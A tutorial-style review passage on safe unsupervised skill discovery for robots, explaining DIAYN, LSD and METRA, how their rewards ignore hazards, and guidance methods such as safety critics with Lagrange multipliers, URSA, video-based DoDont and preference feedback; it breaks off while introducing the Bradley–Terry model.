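# Safe unsupervised skill discovery with few human labels

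## What skill discovery is and why it reaches unsafe states

Unsupervised skill discovery is a branch of reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error using a numerical reward. Usually a person writes that reward for one task at a time, such as points for reaching the door or a penalty for dropping the cup. In skill discovery, the agent (a simulated robot in most published work) practises without a task and learns a set of distinct behaviours, such as walking north, walking east, turning on the spot or rolling over. A controller can then choose among these behaviours to solve a later task with its own reward, called a downstream task.

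Unsupervised skill discovery is appealing mainly because it doesn't need a hand-written reward. Writing and tuning rewards is slow and hardly scales to many tasks, as Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) argued in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*. But an algorithm that rewards only variety has no information about which behaviours people want to avoid, so a robot that learns to travel in every direction will also travel down the stairs. Guided skill discovery is meant to add that information without requiring a full reward. People can supply it as constraints written beforehand, example recordings, judgements during training, or a few labelled states whose labels an algorithm spreads to neighbouring states.

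### A decision process without a reward

The formal setting is a Markov decision process without a reward. It consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, a distribution μ over starting states, and a transition rule p(s'|s,a), which gives the probability of each next state s' after action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For Ant, a four-legged robot in the MuJoCo physics simulator that is widely used in this literature, a state is a list of 29 numbers covering position, orientation, joint angles and velocities, and an action is a set of torques at the joints.

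The agent acts through a policy π(a|s,z), the probability of taking action a in state s given a code z. The code is either a short vector or a number from a fixed list. At the start of each episode, the algorithm draws z from a fixed distribution p(z), then holds it constant while the policy acts for several hundred steps. A skill is the behaviour that one value of z produces. All the skills share a single neural network, so only the input z changes from one skill to another.

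Reinforcement learning needs a reward, so the algorithm computes its own. This intrinsic reward has to be higher when different codes lead to different behaviour. Almost everything about the skills, including how dangerous they are, depends on how the algorithm measures that difference.

### DIAYN, and why standing still can satisfy it

The best-known early answer comes from information theory. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, proposed a method, DIAYN for short, that maximises the mutual information between states and codes:

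I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S)

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about the code before seeing the robot's state, and H(Z|S) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. The designer fixes p(z), so H(Z) is constant and the algorithm can improve the objective only by reducing H(Z|S). This means an observer who sees the robot's state should be able to tell which code it is running.

H(Z|S) is intractable to compute directly, so DIAYN trains a second network, the discriminator q(z|s), to predict the code from the state. The intrinsic reward is log q(z|s) plus a constant, so a policy scores well when it visits states from which the discriminator can identify its code. Eysenbach and colleagues found that simulated robots trained this way learned to walk and jump. In several benchmark environments, one of the learned skills solved the benchmark task even though training had never used that task's reward.

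An example with two equally likely codes shows the weakness. Suppose code A makes Ant stand with one knee bent at 10 degrees, and code B at 12 degrees. A good discriminator tells them apart every time, so the mutual information is one bit, the most that two codes allow. If code A instead sends the robot fifty metres east and code B sends it fifty metres west, the mutual information is still one bit. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) states the general result that I(S;Z) = I(f(S);Z) for any invertible function f. Stretching or shrinking the state space therefore doesn't change the mutual information, so the objective doesn't favour large movements over small ones.

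With so many equally good solutions, training tends to settle on the easiest, and postures are easier than gaits. Postures are also easier to decode, because a robot that holds a pose keeps producing the same distinctive state, while a walking robot passes through many different states, some of which look alike under different codes. Park and colleagues measured the effect in 2022 by averaging the distance between the first and last state of an episode. On Ant and on HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot that runs along a line, DIAYN and a related method, DADS, moved less after training than a policy that acts at random. In a hurdle-jumping task for HalfCheetah, both methods' scores fell as skill training continued.

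One workaround was to give the discriminator only the robot's x and y coordinates, so that the robot had to move for its skill to be recognised. But a person then had to choose which coordinates mattered, and the skills lost any variety outside them. Researchers wanted an objective that favoured large changes by itself.

### Rewarding distance: LSD and METRA

Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery (LSD), the method that Park and colleagues introduced in 2022, can be reached from the mutual-information objective by removing one term. Start with a learned function φ(s) that turns a state into a vector with as many entries as z. The space of these vectors is the latent space. Write Δ = φ(s_T) − φ(s_0) for the displacement in latent space between the start and the end of an episode, and let the discriminator guess z from Δ with a normal distribution. Up to a constant, its log-probability is −½‖z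 − Δ‖², which expands to

Δ·z − ½‖Δ‖² − ½‖z‖²

The last term averages to a constant because p(z) is fixed. The first is large when the displacement points along z. The middle term penalizes long displacements, so the older objective is maximized once Δ equals z, however small the physical movement behind Δ. LSD removes this penalty and keeps Δ·z, so a longer displacement in the direction of z always scores higher.

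That leaves a loophole. Since φ is itself learned, training could raise the score by inflating φ's outputs while the robot stands still. LSD closes it with a limit on φ, for all pairs of states x and y:

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖

The right-hand side is the ordinary Euclidean distance between the two lists of numbers that describe the states. A large latent displacement now requires a large physical one. Finally, the displacement over an episode is the sum of the displacements over its steps, so the algorithm can hand out the reward step by step:

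r(s, z, s') = (φ(s') − φ(s))·z

On Ant this produced skills that run far from the start in almost every direction. Park and colleagues found that φ encoded mostly the x and y coordinates and almost nothing about the leg joints. The robot's position can change by a large amount over time, but its joint angles cannot, because the legs have to swing back and forth to keep it moving.

Euclidean distance only makes sense when the state is a tidy list of physical quantities. For a robot that perceives the world through a camera, the numerical difference between two images tells little about how far apart the two situations are. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, therefore swapped the Euclidean distance for a temporal one: the smallest number of time steps in which the agent could get from one state to the other. Under this measure the limit on φ becomes very simple. For any two consecutive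 states,

‖φ(s') − φ(s)‖ ≤ 1

If each step covers at most one unit in the latent space, two states k steps apart are at most k units apart, so limiting the distance between neighbouring states also limits the distance between states further apart.

METRA derives the same reward from a different starting point. Mutual information compares the joint distribution of states and codes with the distribution they would have if they were independent, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which ignores how far apart the states are. Park and colleagues replaced this divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. They then scored each pair of state and code by φ(s)·z, looked only at the last state of the episode, and centred the codes on zero. This leaves the sum of (φ(s') − φ(s))·z under the limit above.

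Training alternates between the two networks. The algorithm draws codes, runs an episode for each and stores the transitions. It adjusts φ to increase (φ(s') − φ(s))·z, with a penalty whose weight rises when latent steps are longer than one. Then it improves the policy with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using the same expression as the reward. METRA used this loop to learn varied locomotion for a simulated quadruped and humanoid from camera images alone. The paper describes this as the first known case of an unsupervised method doing so.

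LSD and METRA are two cases of a scheme that Park and colleagues, in the controllability paper, stated in general form as ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ d(x,y). They proved that d can be any non-negative function, even one that breaks the usual rules for a distance. Their own d is large for transitions that the current skills rarely produce, and with it a simulated robot arm learned to move an object that earlier methods had ignored. The choice of d also matters for safety because designers can use it to include human information. If d is small in some part of the world, the agent gets little reward for travelling there.

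### A hazard costs nothing

A three-step episode shows what the reward measures. The latent space has two dimensions, and the code z = (1, 0) specifies movement along the first axis. The episode starts at φ(s₀) = (0, 0).

| Step | φ(s) | φ(s') | Change | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (1.0, 0) | (1.0, 0) | 1.0 |
| 2 | (1.0, 0) | (1.9, 0.3) | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.9 |
| 3 | (1.9, 0.3) | (2.8, 0.1) | (0.9, −0.2) | 0.9 |

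No change is longer than one, so METRA's limit holds. The rewards add up to 2.8, and that is also the first coordinate of the final point. The intermediate states cancel: each enters the sum once with a plus sign, as the end of a step, and once with a minus sign, as the start of the next. For an episode of any length,

Σ (φ(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_t))·z = (φ(s_T) − φ(s_0))·z

(In practice the learning algorithm discounts later rewards slightly, typically by a factor of 0.99 per step, so the cancellation is not quite exact.)

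If there is a hole in the floor at (1.9, 0.3), where the robot stands after its second step, the total is still 2.8, because the formula has no term for the hole. If the robot instead takes a wide path around the hole, through (0.8, −0.6) and (1.6, −1.2) to (2.6, −1.2), its rewards are 0.8, 0.8 and 1.0, a total of 2.6, even though every step has length one, the most METRA allows. The detour scores slightly lower than walking through the hole, so when a hazard lies on the straight line, training pushes the policy towards it.

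The reward would reflect a hazard that stopped the robot, since displacement would end there, but not one that harmed the robot or a bystander without slowing the robot down. It also doesn't distinguish hazards that are easy to enter but hard to leave. Park and colleagues note that METRA's latent distance is symmetric, so the distance between two states cannot exceed the number of steps in the shorter direction. If falling off a ledge takes one step and climbing back takes five hundred, the bottom counts as at most one unit from the top.

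Better skill discovery methods can therefore be less safe. DIAYN's static postures are of little use, but a robot that shifts its knees in place rarely runs into anything. In *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025) trained two older methods, DIAYN and LSD, in a simulated circular room with hazardous areas. LSD's skills covered more of the room than DIAYN's, but LSD had no information it could use to avoid the hazards. Hussonnois et al. criticize this whole line of work for linking skills to changes in the environment whether or not those changes are safe or wanted.

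More recent work has mostly pursued other goals. In *Efficient Skill Discovery via Regret-Aware Optimization*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) build on METRA by concentrating practice on skills that are still improving, and they report faster learning and more variety. Their reward differs somewhat from METRA's in that it treats z as a target point in the latent space and rewards each step by how much it reduces the distance to that point. When these rewards are added up, the intermediate distances cancel in the same way, leaving the starting distance minus the final distance. The total again does not depend on the states in between.

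Guided skill discovery has three requirements: the agent should learn many distinct behaviours, it should rarely visit unsafe states, and people should have to give only a few judgements. A motionless robot would meet the last two, and METRA would already be a decent solution if safety were not required. The limit on judgements rules out having people label every state. *COLLIE* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2026) trained Ant for 10,000 rounds of 8 episodes with 200 steps each, or 16 million steps in a single run. A person judging one state per second would need about 185 days without a break to label them all.

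### What counts as unsafe

The definition of "unsafe" varies considerably between experiments in this field, so a score means little unless the reader knows which definition applies.

Sometimes "unsafe" means that the robot is in a forbidden region. The Ant Hole task of Luan and colleagues has four circular holes of radius 12, centred 20 units north, south, east and west of the origin, and a state is bad if the robot is inside one. In their version of Safety Gym, a set of environments for research on safe exploration, a simulated car must keep out of hazard areas.

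A posture can be dangerous wherever the robot is. HalfCheetah can flip onto its back anywhere along its track, so a map of the ground can't mark the danger. The Not-Flip task counts a state as bad when the body's pitch angle exceeds 90 degrees in either direction. Postures are hard to handle for methods that compare raw states, because a standing robot and a fallen one can be at the same spot and differ only in a few angles. Whether a posture is bad also depends on what users want. In 2022, Park and colleagues had LSD learn sixteen separate skills on Ant and counted two flipping skills as evidence of diversity. They also built a downstream task that rewarded the robot for rotating or flipping to a given orientation. In Not-Flip, four years later, a flip counts as a failure. An algorithm that receives only states and transitions has no information about whether its users consider flips useful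 or unsafe.

In some tasks, "unsafe" means only unwanted. In Ant North, every position (x, y) counts as bad unless y ≥ |x|, which leaves a wedge that opens north from the origin. In HalfCheetah Right, everything left of the starting line is bad, and in Ant Range, everything outside a circle of radius 20 around (0, 5) is bad. None of these areas is more harmful than the permitted ones. The tasks test whether a method follows an instruction about where to go, an ability that is easy to test and useful for avoiding harm. A good score on Ant North is evidence that a method respects a boundary, but only indirect evidence that it avoids danger.

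### Two measures, and how unguided METRA scores

To score a set of skills, Luan and colleagues divide the floor into cells of one unit by one unit (for HalfCheetah, strips one unit long) and note which cells the robot visits. They then report two numbers:

- Safe state coverage is the number of distinct safe cells visited minus the number of distinct unsafe cells visited.
- Safe state ratio is the share of all visited cells that are safe.

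Neither is enough alone, as a count for three imaginary robots makes plain.

| Robot | Safe cells | Unsafe cells | Safe state coverage | Safe state ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barely moves | 4 | 0 | +4 | 100% |
| Explores a little | 7 | 3 | +4 | 70% |
| Explores widely | 52 | 48 | +4 | 52% |

All three tie on coverage, although the last has entered 48 unsafe cells and the first none. The ratio separates them, but it ranks the robot that barely moves highest. DIAYN has this problem on Ant Hole, where its ratio is 100% but it covers only about four cells. Both measures also count a cell once, however often the robot returns to it, so they reflect how much unsafe ground the skills reach but not how long they spend there. They suit regions better than postures, since the same spot on the floor is safe for an upright robot and unsafe for one on its back.

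In experiments by Luan and colleagues, METRA without any guidance had an average safe state coverage of −1,425.8 and a safe state ratio of 20.4% on Ant North, and −1,247.4 and 23.9% on Ant Range. These are averages over five training runs. In both tasks, more than three quarters of the states it covered were unsafe. Results varied much more between runs on Ant North, where the standard deviations were 756.1 for coverage and 14.7 percentage points for the ratio, than on Ant Range, where they were 148.0 and 2.1 points.

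These averages give approximate cell counts. On Ant North, a coverage of −1,425.8 with 20.4% of visited cells safe means METRA visited about 2,400 cells, about 490 of them safe and 1,920 unsafe. On Ant Range, it visited about 2,390, with 570 safe and 1,820 unsafe. On Ant Hole, where coverage was +1,179.0 and 74.7% of visited cells were safe, the total was again about 2,390. The totals should be similar because unguided METRA receives no information about the task, so it behaves much the same in all three. Its score ranges from strongly negative to strongly positive because the rule for what counts as unsafe changes.

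In the same experiments, DIAYN has a coverage of −4.2 and a ratio of 0% on Ant North, which fits a robot that touches about four cells near the origin, none of which count as safe. On Ant Range, the reported coverage is +4.2 and the ratio is again 0%. These cannot both be right, because positive coverage requires more safe cells than unsafe ones. The coverage figure is more plausible, since the origin lies well inside the safe circle.

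Geometry explains most of METRA's result on Ant North. The safe region, y ≥ |x|, is a wedge covering a quarter of the plane, and the robot starts near its tip. A robot that spread its skills evenly in all directions would have about 25% of its cells inside the wedge. METRA's 20.4% is close to that, given how much the runs vary. "Unsafe" in this task means only "outside the northern wedge", and the score is heavily negative because the robot walked east, south and west about as readily as north.

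## Saying beforehand what is unsafe: written constraints and example recordings

The most direct way to give a skill discovery algorithm the safety information it lacks is to provide it before training starts. An engineer writes a rule that separates safe states from unsafe ones, or collects recordings of good and bad behaviour, and the agent then practises without further human help.

A written rule such as "the body must not tip past 90 degrees" can classify states that the agent won't reach for hours. A person supervising during training can judge only what the agent has already done, so the first fall comes before the first label. Applying a written rule also takes almost no effort. In *Safety-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2023) ran 16,000 simulated environments in parallel with episodes of 300 steps, or 4.8 million states if each runs one episode. A program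 can check all of them, far more than a person could label.

### A critic that estimates the risk of a violation

Kim, Kwon and colleagues worked with a simulated two-armed robot that handles a box on a table. They defined safety with an indicator I(s), which is 1 if state s breaks any limit and 0 otherwise. They aimed to find diverse skills while keeping the probability of an unsafe state below a threshold ε that the user chooses.

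The indicator alone gives no warning. An arm that swings at full speed towards the end of its joint's range is still in a safe state one step before it gets there, when it can no longer stop. The method therefore trains a safety critic, Q_safe(s,a), which is a network that estimates the chance of a violation now or later if the agent takes action a in state s. Later violations count for less. The critic has to satisfy

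Q_safe(s,a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q_safe(s',a')]

If the state is unsafe, the value is 1 and the calculation stops. If it is safe, the value is the expected value one step later, multiplied by a discount γ slightly below one. With γ = 0.9, for example, a state from which the arm is certain to hit its limit in three steps has a value of 0.9³, or about 0.73. If the arm hits the limit half the time, the value is about 0.36. Training adjusts the network until the two sides of the equation agree on recorded steps, so high values spread backwards from each violation to the actions that led to it.

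The critic then enters skill training as a second term in the objective. The policy maximises the following expression while a number λ ≥ 0 minimises it:

E[Q_skill(s,a,z) − λ · (Q_safe(s,a) − ε)]

Q_skill estimates the future intrinsic reward, for which Kim, Kwon and colleagues used LSD's (φ(s') − φ(s))·z. The critic lowers the score of risky actions by an amount that depends on λ, without blocking any, and the policy gradually learns to prefer others.

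### How a Lagrange multiplier enforces a limit

The number λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a standard tool for turning a problem with a limit into one without. To maximise a value V while keeping a cost C at or below zero, the method uses the single score V − λC and alternates between two updates. The first update improves the policy's score while λ stays fixed. The second raises λ in proportion to C when C is above zero and lowers λ when C is below zero, but never lets λ become negative. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes this as often the most practical way to train a policy under constraints.

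Suppose a robot has only two gaits. The fast one has V = 10 and C = +1, so it breaks the limit, and the careful one has V = 6 and C = −1. λ starts at zero and changes by 0.8 times the cost at each update.

| Update | λ | Fast gait: 10 − λ | Careful gait: 6 + λ | Policy picks | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.0 | 6.0 | fast | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 9.2 | 6.8 | fast | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 8.4 | 7.6 | fast | 2.4 |
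| 4 | 2.4 | 7.6 | 8.4 | careful | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 8.4 | 7.6 | fast | 2.4 |

After the third update the policy alternates between the gaits, and its average cost is zero, which is the limit. Real training takes much smaller steps, and a real policy can also use intermediate gaits, so it usually settles near the limit instead of alternating. The engineer only has to state the limit, and the updates find the weight at which the policy meets it, which is about 2 in this example. With a fixed penalty the engineer would have to guess that weight, and any guess below 2 would leave the robot in the fast gait. *SafeDojo* (2026), a recent method for training robot policies inside a learned simulation, uses a multiplier for this reason.

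In the example, the robot breaks the limit three times before λ is large enough to change its behaviour, because λ rises only in response to violations. The limit also applies to an average, so the policy can offset a violation with good behaviour at another time. The objective of Kim, Kwon and colleagues uses a single λ for all skills and states, so a set of skills could still satisfy the limit if it contained a few dangerous skills among many harmless ones.

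### What the two-armed robot learned

Five written limits defined an unsafe state for this robot:

- a joint beyond 95% of its physical range
- a joint turning faster than 10 radians per second
- a contact force of 100 newtons or more on the robot
- a hand moving faster than 2 metres per second
- the box outside the robot's reach

These thresholds were the only safety information people supplied. The safety rate is the share of episodes in which the robot never broke any of them, which is a much stricter test than the average in the training objective.

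The algorithm drew a new random code every 100 steps, so each training episode chained three skills. This matters because a later controller will also chain skills, and a movement that is safe from the starting position may be dangerous from where the previous skill ended. All codes had length one, which keeps the controller from choosing a code unlike any the policy has practised.

Skill training took less than 12 hours on a single graphics processor. A smaller ε gave a higher safety rate, as expected, and the rates settled early in training. When Kim, Kwon and colleagues changed how long the robot held each code, the safety rate hardly changed. In episodes longer than those used in training, the rate fell gradually but stayed above 90%.

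Whether 90% is good enough depends on the hazard, since it allows a violation in up to one episode in ten. That is tolerable for a joint that briefly turns too fast, but much less so for a heavy blow to someone standing nearby. An earlier version of the work was titled *Safety-Guaranteed Skill Discovery for Robot Manipulation Tasks*, and the later term "safety-aware" describes the method better. The safety rates were measured on randomly chained skills in a simulator, so they don't guarantee safety when a human operator chooses the sequence. The project page nonetheless suggests that a person could safely steer the robot by choosing skills live, on the grounds that the skills inherently satisfy the constraints.

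The results were more striking when the skills were reused. Kim, Kwon and colleagues trained a controller to choose among the learned skills to turn the box to a target orientation, move it to a target position, or do both. With skills learned without constraints, almost every episode contained a violation in all three tasks. The constrained skills were much safer, and the controller learned the tasks faster with them. They also did better than a policy that learned each task from scratch with its own safety critic. Kim, Kwon and colleagues suggest that the constraints help by leaving the controller fewer behaviours to search through.

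Part of that gain probably comes from the fifth limit, which keeps the box within reach. That is useful in every task where the robot must place the box somewhere within reach, so the limit is both a safety rule and a hint about the tasks. Kim, Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that it wouldn't suit a task such as throwing. The other four limits apply to almost any robot arm.

### URSA: a limit for every skill, on a real robot

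In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) used written constraints while training a physical robot rather than a simulated one. Their method, Unsupervised Real-world Skill Acquisition (URSA), trained a Unitree A1, a commercial four-legged robot.

A code in URSA is a target instead of a direction. A feature function turns each state into a short vector, and the code z specifies what that vector should average while the skill runs. If the features record which feet touch the ground, the code (0.8, 0.3, 0.8, 0.3) specifies a gait, something like a limp, in which the two left feet are down 80% of the time and the two right feet 30%. An engineer can choose the features, or a network can learn them by compressing joint angles and body height into two numbers.

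For safety, an engineer writes a cost function c(s) that is at most zero if s belongs to a hand-defined set of safe states, and above zero otherwise. A critic then estimates the expected discounted cost of running skill z from state s:

C(s,z) = E[c(s_t) + γ·c(s_{t+1}) + γ²·c(s_{t+2}) + … | s_t = s]

With URSA's γ of 0.995 and 20 control steps per second, a cost ten seconds ahead has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. The full problem is to maximise the expected reward V(s,z) while keeping the robot's average features within a distance δ of z and C(s,z) ≤ 0.

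Both limits have multipliers, λ₁ for the distance to the target and λ₂ for safety. Each is the output of a network that receives s and z, so λ₂ can be high for a skill that tends to topple the robot and low for the rest. This removes a weakness of the single multiplier, under which safe skills can compensate for dangerous ones. Grillotti and colleagues also changed the formula. Training was more stable when they kept both multipliers between 0 and 1 and maximised

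(1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)·V − λ₁(1 − λ₂)·(distance − δ) − λ₂·C

Raising λ₂ in this formula also reduces the weight on the reward, so capping the multiplier doesn't weaken the limit. Normally it would, because a large enough reward could outweigh the largest possible penalty. With λ₁ at zero, a λ₂ of 0.5 gives reward and cost equal weight, and at 0.9 the cost counts nine times as much. At 1 the reward and the target drop out, and the policy tries only to reduce the cost.

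URSA has a second safeguard in how it picks skills to practise. It keeps a repertoire of up to 4,096 feature vectors, all from safe states the robot has visited, and draws new targets from near them. When the repertoire is full, the algorithm adds each new vector and then discards whichever one lies closest to a neighbour, so the collection spreads out over the safe behaviours the robot can reach.

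Different costs c(s) can fit the same definition yet allow very different amounts of falling. In the main experiment, a state was safe if a score for upright posture, r_upr, was above 0.7, and the cost was c = 0.7 − r_upr. This cost is negative while the robot stands, so time spent upright builds up credit. If the score is 1 for a robot standing straight and 0 for one lying down, each upright step contributes −0.3 and each fallen step +0.7. Ignoring the discount, a skill could then spend 30% of its time on the ground and still satisfy C ≤ 0. In a second experiment, in which the robot had to match given speeds, Grillotti and colleagues summed max(0.7 − r, 0) over four posture scores. That cost is never negative, so standing well earns no credit, and the limit holds only if the robot is expected never to leave the safe set.

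The real robot collected five hours of data, roughly 360,000 control steps. URSA used this data to build a model of the robot's movements, and the policy did most of its learning in that model, which reduced the amount of physical practice needed. A person still had to carry the robot back whenever it left the training area.

To measure diversity, Grillotti and colleagues divided the possible average joint angles into cells and counted how many the skills reached. In simulation, URSA covered about four times as many cells as two baselines. A wider spread was to be expected, because URSA aims at 512 behaviours, while one baseline learns a single behaviour and the other learns eight. Grillotti and colleagues also tested whether the repertoire helps a damaged robot, which is a better test of its value. They disabled joints or whole legs and gave the robot eight attempts to find a skill that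 still worked. URSA did better than the baselines in five of nine kinds of damage in simulation and in three of five on the real robot, where each result comes from two runs.

Grillotti and colleagues don't report how often the robot fell or broke the limit in those five hours. The experiment is good evidence that a real robot can learn many gaits in an afternoon under a written safety limit, but it doesn't show how much the limit contributed. Neither baseline isolates the limit's effect, and the reward also encouraged the robot to stay upright, since the robot earned points for moving forward only when r_upr was above 0.7. Because of that reward, URSA isn't strictly skill discovery without a task.

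### Eight videos instead of a rule

Some behaviour is easier to show than to define, so *Do's and Don'ts* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) replaces the written rule with videos. Its method, DoDont, usually needs four videos of behaviour to learn and four of behaviour to avoid.

Before skill training, a classifier learns to tell "do" videos from "don't" videos. It takes a pair of consecutive frames and outputs a number p(s,s') between 0 and 1. Its training pairs are labelled 1 if they come from a "do" video and 0 if they come from a "don't" video. Giving each video a single label saves work but introduces errors, because a video of a flip usually begins with the robot upright, and those frames are labelled "don't" as well. The classifier stays fixed after this stage.

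Its output then serves as the distance in a distance-maximising objective. The limit on the latent space becomes

‖φ(s') − φ(s)‖ ≤ p(s,s')

so the robot can travel far in the latent space only through steps that resemble the "do" videos. This signal arrives late, because φ has to adapt to the limit before the reward reflects it. In a test on a simulated quadruped, the robot's running score dropped at first, and it took a long time to stand up again. Kim, Lee and colleagues therefore moved p out of the limit and into the reward:

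r = p(s,s') · (φ(s') − φ(s))·z, with ‖φ(s') − φ(s)‖ ≤ 1

The derivation divides φ(s) by p(s,s'), which depends on two states, so it is exact only where p barely changes from one step to the next. The change adds one line of code to METRA and sends the signal to the policy from the start.

The multiplication also lowers the reward for crossing hazards. In the three-step METRA example from the previous section, walking straight through the hole earned 2.8 and the detour earned 2.6. Suppose the classifier outputs 0.1 for the steps into and out of the hole, and 1 for every other step. The straight path now earns 1.0 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 1.18, while the detour still earns 2.6.

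Kim, Lee and colleagues tested DoDont on two kinds of danger. In the first, the left half of the environment was hazardous and the right half safe, and the videos showed robots moving right and left. The researchers introduced a metric called safe state coverage for this experiment. METRA spread over both halves, while DoDont covered the safe half and mostly avoided the hazardous one. METRA also did this very well when given a hand-written weight of 1 on the right and 0 on the left, so the videos weren't necessary for a hazard with such a simple boundary.

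The second danger was rolling and flipping, and the "do" behaviour was running. DoDont learned to run upright on both the quadruped and the two-legged Cheetah. The hand-written alternative, a reward for running minus a reward for flipping, failed on Cheetah because ordinary running sometimes tilted the body enough to trigger the flipping term. Kim, Lee and colleagues conclude that hand-written rewards don't scale to several intentions at once. That may be true of rewards that add everything into one number, but the failure isn't evidence against written limits like those used by Kim, Kwon and colleagues, which could prohibit flipping beyond a certain angle and still allow running.

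DoDont learned to make a quadruped run in all directions from "do" videos that showed it running in only a few. One "do" video and one "don't" video were enough to produce running. The "don't" videos were important. When Kim, Lee and colleagues stopped the classifier from lowering the reward for bad steps, the robot took much longer to learn to run.

The eight videos took a lot of work to make. To produce the "do" videos for the locomotion tasks, Kim, Lee and colleagues first trained an expert policy for over two million steps, then recorded it. This training used the true task reward, which skill discovery is supposed to spare people from writing. They list the need for videos from the same environment as a limitation and hope that ordinary video, or video from generative models, could eventually replace them.

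### Learning which movements matter

Klemsdal, Herland and Murad (2021), in *Learning Task Agnostic Skills with Data-driven Guidance*, used recordings differently, with a classifier rather than a person selecting the coordinates that DIAYN's discriminator receives.

The classifier learns to distinguish states visited by an expert policy from states visited by a random one. Its input comes from a linear encoder that compresses the full state into three or five numbers. Once the classifier is accurate, the method discards it and keeps the encoder. DIAYN then runs as usual, except that its discriminator predicts the skill's code from those few numbers. The discriminator can't tell apart skills that differ only in ways the encoder ignores, so those differences earn no reward.

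Klemsdal and colleagues trained 50 skills on each of three simulated robots, using ten expert recordings of 1,000 steps per robot. They measured how far each skill moved along the axis on which the expert ran. The table shows averages over five training runs, all using an encoder that outputs five numbers.

| Robot | Method | Farthest backward | Median | Farthest forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | DIAYN | −9.7 | 0.0 | 76.6 |
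| HalfCheetah | DIAYN with encoder | −129.0 | 0.7 | 121.2 |
| Hopper | DIAYN | −1.0 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| Hopper | DIAYN with encoder | −3.1 | 0.1 | 7.0 |
| Ant | DIAYN | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Ant | DIAYN with encoder | −0.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

On HalfCheetah and Hopper, the most mobile skills went much further, but judging by the medians, at least half the skills still hardly moved. On Ant, the encoder made no real difference. It encoded the speeds of the robot's eight joints as well as its forward speed, so twitching one leg could look much like walking, and twitching is easier to learn.

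These experiments didn't test safety, and the HalfCheetah result suggests that the method would do badly at avoiding unsafe behaviour. The expert ran forward, yet the largest gain was in running backward. The encoder keeps the dimensions along which expert and random states differ, and DIAYN spreads its skills along those dimensions in both directions. If the recordings showed safe and unsafe behaviour, the encoder would preserve the difference between them, and DIAYN's objective would also reward skills at the unsafe end. DoDont avoids this because it keeps the classifier's output, which is high for one kind of behaviour and low for the other. Luan and colleagues later adapted both methods to labels gathered during training and used them as baselines.

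### Hazards nobody thought of

A written rule can cover a hazard the agent has never met, but only if the rule's author thought of it. Hussonnois and colleagues' main objection to deciding in advance is that the user's knowledge limits what written constraints can contain, and an agent that explores widely may find dangers that the user doesn't know about. Their example is a humanoid robot that delivers a glass of water by carrying it on its back, which few people would have thought to forbid. Similarly, the two-armed robot could press a fragile box against the table with 90 newtons until the box cracked and still satisfy all five limits.

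Recordings have the same problem, because nobody can film a failure that no one has thought of yet, and a classifier trained on videos does little better than guess when it sees behaviour unlike anything in them. Good demonstrations are also hard to collect. Hussonnois and colleagues expect that having only a few will make the learned skills less diverse, although DoDont's quadruped learned to move in more directions than its videos showed. Luan and colleagues warn that a network trained on very little human information may overfit, learning accidental details of its few examples.

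But people can rule out a behaviour's effects without foreseeing the behaviour. A force limit of 100 newtons applies to a punch, a fall onto the table and a collision between the two arms, even if the engineer thought of none of them. A posture limit covers every way of falling over. *SLAC* (2025), a method that learns movements in simulation and then uses them on a real robot, penalises large actions, abrupt changes of action, collisions and excessive force. The same safety reward worked without changes in all its environments and real-robot tasks. Its four terms describe physical stress on the robot and its surroundings, so they don't depend on the task.

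Written rules work best when harm involves something the robot or simulator can measure, such as force, speed or tilt, and work badly when it depends on what people want. For example, a rule against carrying a glass awkwardly would need to define "awkwardly", but people can recognise awkward carrying far more easily than they can define it.

The published experiments rarely test this difference. In the tasks of Luan and colleagues, the hazards are circles, wedges and a 90-degree limit on pitch, each of which fits in one line of code. Hussonnois and colleagues mostly simulated human judgements with a programmed reward function. An engineer who can program a simulated labeller's answers could usually write the same rule as a constraint. Such experiments can show whether a method learns from feedback, but not whether feedback catches hazards nobody foresaw.

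Grillotti and colleagues' robot learned to walk under a single hand-written threshold on posture. They still think writing every constraint beforehand has limits, and they suggest learning the safety boundary from data as a next step, particularly for environments that change.

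## Asking people during training: preferences and behaviour categories

People can also judge behaviour as it appears during training instead of describing it beforehand. This lets them object to hazards nobody foresaw, such as the glass of water on the robot's back. *Controlled Diversity with Preference* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2023) gives the example of a cooking robot that practises varied movements with a kitchen knife and may learn some that harm people.

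The questions also change as the agent's skills develop. Early in training, a robot mostly twitches near its starting point, so there's little to judge. Once it can cross a room, people can judge its routes, including any that pass hazards it couldn't reach before. A fixed set of recordings can't adapt to what the agent has learned. Judging is also less work than demonstrating, since people only have to recognise good behaviour.

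The drawback is still that the robot falls for the first time before anyone has given it a label. This is harmless in a simulator, but a physical robot may break a leg.

### From a choice to a reward

Most methods of this kind collect preference feedback. The algorithm shows a person two segments, short runs of consecutive states from the agent's practice, and the person picks the better one. But reinforcement learning needs a reward for every step, so the algorithm has to find rewards that would explain the person's choices.

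It does this with a reward model r̂(s,a), a network that scores each action in each state. The score R of a segment is the sum of r̂ over its steps. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, converts two such scores into the probability that a person prefers segment 1:

P(1 over 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

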